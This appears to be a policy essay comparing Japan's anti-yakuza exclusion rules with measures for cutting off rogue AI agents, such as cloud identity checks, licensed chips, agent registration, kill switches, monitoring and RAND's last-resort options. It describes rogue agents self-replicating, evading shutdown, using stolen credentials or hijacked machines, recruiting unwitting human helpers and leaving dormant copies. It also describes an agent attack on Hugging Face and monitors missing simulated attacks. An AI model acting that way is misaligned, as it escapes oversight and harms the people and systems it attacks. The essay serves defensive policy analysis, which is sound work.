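Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, are the closest equivalent to Japan's landlords. American banks must verify their customers' identities, and cloud companies could do the same. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

This check shows which person or company opened an account, but not whether an AI agent is now using it. Japan's exclusion clauses have the same weakness against tokuryu who buy other people's accounts. Still, the check gives investigators someone to question, and a cloud company can close an account much faster than a landlord can evict a tenant.

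Governments could also track the chips that run advanced AI by recording shipments, counting stocks and requiring the chips to transmit their location. American export controls already limit who can buy the most advanced chips abroad, but they don't restrict what buyers run on them.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a stricter version in which chips would work only with a valid operating license, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Because the chip itself would enforce this, a rogue agent could not get around the rule by deceiving or bribing a salesperson. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they would need stronger protection against sophisticated attacks, and that every country with access to such chips would have to cooperate. Licensing would not affect chips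 already sold without the mechanism, or small models that run on ordinary computers.

### Money and accounts

A rogue agent cannot open an ordinary bank account in its own name, because the bank has to identify a person or a company. It could use a borrowed or stolen identity, or avoid banks by using cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) treats being able to acquire cryptocurrency as virtually the same as being able to acquire resources in general, because it is so easy to swap for goods and services. Cutting the agent off would then depend on exchanges refusing to convert its cryptocurrency and sellers refusing to accept it.

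Companies can already cut off their own agents. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can stop one request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. Axios quotes the company as saying that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But this is more like an employer taking back a key card than a landlord refusing to rent to a yakuza member, because it doesn't affect an agent that is using another company's credentials.

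### Registering AI agents

Japanese banks can refuse yakuza because police have files on them. Nobody could keep a similar list of rogue agents, which can copy themselves or start again under another name. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect rogue agents, points out that existing methods of tracking attackers assume human motives and speed.

Several proposals therefore reverse the list. Services would admit the agents on a register and refuse all others.

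Arbel and colleagues want the law to require any agent taking economically significant actions to present a credential from one of the corporations they propose. The business dealing with the agent would have to check the credential against a public register, which would take a fraction of a second. The register could also list what the agent may do, such as spend up to $10,000.

They do not think the market would achieve this by itself. Some sellers prefer anonymous customers, and others would rather not check, because nobody can blame them for what they did not know. The article suggests that a business that failed to check could share liability for the harm an agent caused. This is harsher than Tokyo's ordinance, under which most businesses would first receive a recommendation.

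The proposal has a large gap because it adds no new checks for people buying things for themselves, and a rogue agent could pretend to be one of them. To close it, sellers would have to make every customer prove that they were human, and people would lose much more privacy. Arbel and colleagues also expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered customers because registered customers can be sued, but a seller who has been paid in advance has much less need to sue.

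### A worked design: the Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) presents the most detailed design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA).

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to rent servers. The retailer registers the agent, ideally when creating it, and signs a machine-readable document that lets the agent spend up to $5,000 a month. The register links the agent to the retailer, but the public cannot see the retailer's name. The registrar discloses it only as the law provides, much as Japanese police confirm that someone is a yakuza member only as far as a case requires.

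When the agent orders a server, software attached to the agent checks the order against the document, then allows the order, blocks it or sends it to a person to decide. The cloud company's software also checks the agent's credential. If the agent copies itself, the copy needs its own credential, which cannot give it more authority than the original had. Every participating business would refuse a copy that escaped without one.

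A company can adopt this rule on its own by refusing unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues expect each company that does so to put pressure on its trading partners to register their agents. Exclusion clauses spread through Japanese business in a similar way. AULA has no fixed penalty for a supplier that lets an unregistered agent in. The paper relies mostly on companies' own interests and their directors' legal duties, though a regulator could make registration a condition of doing regulated business.

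| Measure | Who checks | What leads to a refusal | What a careless supplier risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's exclusion ordinances | Banks, landlords and other businesses | A customer's declaration or police files | Usually a recommendation, then public naming |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | The cloud company | Missing or false identity documents | Fines, if the rules follow those for banks |
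| Licensed chips | The chip | No valid license | Nothing, because the chip stops by itself |
| Registration under Arbel and colleagues' proposal | Any business dealing with an agent | A credential that does not match the register | Shared liability for harm |
| AULA | Software at each participating business | No valid credential | No fixed penalty |

AULA works only when an agent has to deal with another party that has adopted the rule. It cannot stop an agent from breaking into a computer. Its benefit therefore rises with the share of agents on the register, so the paper recommends requiring registration before unregistered agents become common. Japan, by contrast, introduced its yakuza ordinances long after the syndicates had moved into ordinary business.

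The system would also depend on whoever maintains its technical standards, currently Nooriam, the company that developed them. The paper suggests that an independent body could take over. A separate proposal by Kevin Werbach has three levels of registration. The highest requires the operator to post a bond, which could be used to compensate victims.

Registration would burden people whose agents do no harm. Some Japanese companies refuse to deal with yakuza even when the law doesn't require it, and cautious businesses might likewise refuse any agent that is hard to verify. That would favor large companies over hobbyists and small developers.

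In November 2026, registering AI agents was still mostly a proposal. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) noted that they lacked the identity and registration systems that people take for granted. Blycha and colleagues reviewed digital identity arrangements in Australia, Singapore, India, Vietnam, the United States and the European Union, and found that none yet covered AI agents. The EU's AI Act requires providers to register certain high-risk systems in a database. But the database records the product and its provider, not what an agent does from day to day, and it probably leaves out most agents.

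### Would rogue agents stay small?

In 2024 METR argued that it would be impractical for authorities to shut down rogue agents running on many hidden clusters of computers. Its researchers disagreed about whether such agents would reach a dangerous scale. If METR is right about the clusters, the group would lose only a small share of its agents in each round, and even a modest success rate would let it grow.

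Others think legitimate companies' far greater computing power would keep groups of rogue agents small. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem. Known companies own most of the best chips, so rogue agents would have to buy or steal computing power, and the more they took, the easier they would be to notice. As a group grew, each successful purchase or theft would add fewer agents.

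This is a good reason to doubt that rogue agents could outgrow everyone else, but it is less reassuring about the damage they could do, since about 700 agents were enough for the attack on Hugging Face. The argument also depends on companies quickly turning their computing power to defense, when paying customers are already using much of it.

Evidence since 2024 has strengthened the case for METR's concern but has not settled the disagreement. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves, but in October 2026 Anthropic reported that an openly available model could do so in a simplified test. The Hugging Face attack is not evidence for or against METR's claim about hidden clusters, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers.

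*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, concluded that nobody could enforce a shutdown once a self-sustaining group of agents was loose. The limits it discusses on how much agents can spend and how many can run would therefore be more useful before an escape than after it.

In an exercise that the research organization RAND ran four times, participants acted as senior advisers to the US president during a global cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue agents were responsible. But the scenario began with the agents already widespread, so the exercise cannot show how likely they are to spread that far. Participants also wanted incompatible responses depending on whether the attacker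 was China, a terrorist group or a rogue AI. Suppliers could face a similar problem, because cutting off a hostile government's agents might require different measures from cutting off agents that nobody controls.

### Ways around exclusion

Stolen access is probably the most serious problem. No supplier has agreed to deal with an agent that uses someone else's password, and the agent looks like a trusted customer to the cloud company. Criminals already take over other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and Crawley and Tanaka warn that rogue agents could use hijacked machines in a similar way. Registration would not prevent this, so computer owners would need better security and cloud companies would have to detect unusual activity.

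A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off an agent that depends on it, but it cannot take back an openly released model that thousands of people have downloaded. Agents using a downloaded model would still need computers, which makes checks by cloud companies more important, though anyone with suitable hardware could run the agents at home.

A yakuza member could not escape Japan's ordinances by moving to another prefecture. An AI agent can rent computers abroad in minutes, and a country that did not require checks could attract customers who wanted to avoid them. Arbel and colleagues propose that countries recognize one another's registered agents, as they recognize one another's companies. This would help honest businesses trade across borders but would do little about a government that refused to join.

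Human accomplices could supply whatever a rogue agent could not get for itself, for example by renting a server or opening a bank account. A ban on knowingly lending a name, like the one in Tokyo's ordinance, could cover this, but it would have little effect on someone who had answered an ordinary job advertisement and did not know who was paying. Banks and job platforms could look for suspicious payments, but they would often catch the helper and not the agent.

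The last problem is speed. Tokyo's public safety commission can take months to move from a recommendation to an order, whereas the Hugging Face attack took days. OpenAI now plans for its staff to pause any suspicious activity they don't identify as a false alarm within 30 minutes. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

Faster responses depend on detecting the problem. When Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results may not reflect how often its monitoring would miss ordinary misbehavior.

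*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic cutoffs for accidents, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. For AI that deliberately resists control, it recommends that authorities escalate step by step, starting with monitoring and isolation, then cutting off networks and computing power, and shutting down power supplies only in the most extreme cases.

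Cutting off computing power might not end the threat. Gruetzemacher warns that agents could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart them once the restrictions eased. Authorities would have to find the copies before lifting the restrictions, while hospitals and businesses pressed for service to be restored.

### RAND's last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three measures that the United States could in principle take quickly and alone if rogue AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

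The most destructive is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space. The pulse sends high voltages through wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. But one detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. The world has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

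Data centers might also survive. A building with metal siding and no windows would cut the strength of the field inside to about a tenth. The electricity grid would be more exposed, so the pulse could cripple the people fighting the AI without disabling the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

An internet shutdown would interfere with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or physically disconnect important equipment. This could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but it would also disrupt services people need to live. A complete shutdown is unlikely because the internet has many alternative routes across many countries. Copies could also keep working offline on their own computers.

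Specialized AI could be more precise. The RAND paper discusses "digital vermin" and "hunter/killer AI", tools meant to counter the rogue system without destroying the infrastructure around it. These tools are still speculative, might not work against a sophisticated opponent and could themselves escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis matters most. The paper leaves out more local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to particular data centers, so Vermeer's doubts apply to AI that has already spread worldwide, not to an incident that responders catch while the agents are still running in a few known places.
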